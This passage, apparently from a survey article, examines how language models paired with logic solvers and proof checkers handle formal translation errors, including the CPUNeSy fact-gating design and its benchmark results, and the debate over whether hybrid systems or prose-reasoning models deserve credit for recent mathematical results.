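Outside mathematics, the premises also have to be true. Even a perfect translation and a perfect solver cannot correct a data-entry error. As in the early systems, the more facts a conclusion needs, the more likely it is that at least one of them is wrong.

### Measuring translation errors

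A sentence often has more than one correct formal translation, which makes errors hard to count. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) therefore starts from the range of formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept for a sentence. It compares a candidate translation with these by provable equivalence, so harmless differences in notation do not count as errors. A candidate can fail this test even if it is well formed and provable.

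*Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined translations from English into Lean by seven systems. A review of 145 translations rejected for their meaning confirmed that 132 contained real errors. Many were plain mistakes, such as statements that are always true or conditions that nothing can satisfy. The review did not cover accepted translations, so these figures do not give an overall error rate.

Formulas in first-order logic have similar problems. In one test in *FOL-Proof* (2026), 1,288 of 3,000 translations by language models were malformed. A solver can at least reject those. The other 1,712 were readable formulas that might or might not have the right meaning, and asking another language model to judge them hardly helped. One judge, a Mistral model, accepted 97.8% of the correct translations but rejected only 4.8% of the incorrect ones. If 20% of translations are wrong before such a check,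 the calculation is:

```
correct and accepted:    0.80 × 0.978 = 0.782
wrong and accepted:      0.20 × 0.952 = 0.190
wrong share of accepted translations:   0.190 / 0.972 ≈ 19.6%
```

A stricter method translates the formula back into English and then into logic again, and compares the two formulas. In the same test, methods of this type rejected almost all translations, including most of the correct ones.

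Comparing independent translations by two models can catch errors that only one of them makes. *HyperLogic* (2026), a Chinese reasoning test, used this method along with several audits and human experts, but still warns that both models may misread a sentence in the same way.

### Controlling what a model may write

Li and colleagues designed CPUNeSy to limit the damage from bad translations by controlling which facts a language model may add to the solver's store. The designer first separates predicates that a text can state directly from those that only rules can establish. In the giving example, the model may write gives(john, mary, book), but it may not write owns(mary, book) or can-sell(mary, book). It therefore cannot slip in the conclusion as a premise. The system then works in four steps:

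1. The model reads the text twice and proposes a set of facts each time.
2. A gate rejects facts that use a forbidden predicate. In some applications, a language model also rechecks the facts against the text.
3. An exact program derives an answer from each set.
4. The system answers only if the two results agree and pass the checks. Otherwise it abstains.

Each answer comes with a certificate that records its premises and derivation steps. Li and colleagues proved that the conclusion follows from the admitted premises if the program that checks the steps is sound. They did not prove that the premises match the text, because for natural language that depends on how the model interprets the text.

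They tested the design on 240 legal questions that take two to four steps to answer. Some questions lacked a link in the middle of the chain of reasoning, so a careless reader would reach a conclusion that does not follow. An abstention counts as an error in this table.

| Method | All questions | Questions with a missing link |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 84.6% | 69.2% |
| Chain-of-thought with the relevant rules supplied | 87.9% | 75.8% |
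| Logic-LM | 83.3% | 68.3% |
| Solver, one reading, no gate | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| CPUNeSy | 97.1% | 98.3% |

Most of the gain came from the solver. Without the gate, the solver answered 237 questions correctly. CPUNeSy answered 233, all correctly, and abstained on the other seven. The difference is not statistically significant. In these runs, the prompt listed the predicates the model should use, but nothing enforced the restriction. Li and colleagues later tested an enforced barrier by replaying the recorded answers with forbidden facts added.

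The recheck against the text had a clearer effect on ContractNLI, a test of what contracts imply. With the model DeepSeek, 252 wrong answers remained after the comparison of two readings. The recheck removed 63 of them, along with 51 correct answers. With another model, Seed, it removed 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 correct ones. If correct answers carry no penalty, the recheck is worthwhile for DeepSeek when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.8 times the penalty for an abstention. For Seed, the ratio must exceed 2.75. This tradeoff might be more acceptable in a law firm than in a search engine.

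Comparing more readings of a text does not remove errors that the readings share. If a model misunderstands a phrase the same way every time, all its readings agree on the wrong answer. Li and colleagues show that the error rate then stays close to the proportion of questions with such a misunderstanding, however many readings the system compares. On the legal questions, DeepSeek and a Qwen model made mostly shared errors, and with these models CPUNeSy scored 7.9 points lower than the better of the two chain-of-thought methods.

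### The dispute over credit

Belle and Marcus see the success of language models paired with solvers and proof checkers as support for neural-symbolic systems and as evidence against the view that bigger models and more data are enough. They count AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof and language models that run computer code as hybrids. They argue mainly that reasoning must still work when the names in a problem change. They think language models may handle familiar problems well but fail on slight variations, which in their view makes a separate solver "unavoidable". They call hybrids probably necessary for progress but not sufficient.

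This dispute depends partly on what counts as a hybrid. Belle and Marcus acknowledge that running Python code may not be neural-symbolic in the same sense as calling a logic solver, but they leave the question open. Under a broad definition, nearly every modern AI product is a hybrid, so we can learn little about logic from the success of hybrids.

Lappin distinguishes injective hybrids, which put symbolic structure inside the network or its training data (such as the syntax trees added to BERT), from federative hybrids, which keep the network and the reasoner as separate systems connected by an interface. He found little benefit from injective hybrids and suggests that networks may represent regularities in a form that does not combine well with symbols. He also notes that a study of diabetes diagnosis, which built logical operations into a network's units, reported an F1 score (a combined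 measure of precision and recall) of 0.69, compared with 0.64 for the best conventional method. The study did not compare its network with the same network without the logic.

His first federative example, FFNSL, uses a network to label images and an inductive logic program to learn rules from the labels. In tasks such as recognising valid sudoku grids, it needed much less training data than purely neural systems and handled rotated images better. In his second example, a language model translates optimisation problems, such as finding the shortest route through several cities, for a conventional solver. GPT-4o improved significantly with the solver, but Llama 3.1 70B did not do well even with it.

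This contrast favours separation, but the two classes faced different tasks. A solver clearly helps in finding the best route, whereas nobody expects a syntax tree to greatly improve a model that has already learned a good deal of grammar. A fairer test would use both designs on the same problems. Lappin asks for more comparisons between current models with and without symbolic parts.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from models that reason in ordinary language. In July 2025, an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at that year's Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It wrote its proofs in prose, and a post in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of discussions among Lean users, stressed that it had no internet access and used no tools, including Lean. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had solved four problems using formal proofs and questions translated by hand.

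Using a solver can reduce accuracy when the text is difficult to formalise. On ContractNLI, chain-of-thought answered about 80% of the questions correctly with both Seed and DeepSeek. Logic-LM got none right, and the best of the other older solver pipelines reached 57% with Seed and 70% with DeepSeek. CPUNeSy did slightly better than chain-of-thought with Seed and worse with DeepSeek. It beat chain-of-thought with both models only when it passed the questions it would otherwise have left unanswered to the same model to answer without the solver.

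More than half of the results in OpenAI's October 2026 release had no complete Lean proof when Leech and colleagues counted them, so the model had presented those arguments only in prose. Still, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who specialize in formal proof, write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally".

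These results are evidence against the claim that a model needs a separate solver to reason well, at least in mathematics, but exact checking is still useful. OpenAI warns in its repository notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", and it has withdrawn three papers because of a sign error. None of the three had a Lean proof. Human experts can also find such errors, but they can't quickly read all 722 papers in the release.

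Symbolic programs may also contribute during training, where users cannot see them. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) describes a method that uses a solver to reward a language model for reasoning steps that establish something new. Part of such a model's skill could come from the solver even if the model later reasons in prose without one. OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten of its October results, which is too little for outsiders to work out how much the model's success depended on symbolic tools.
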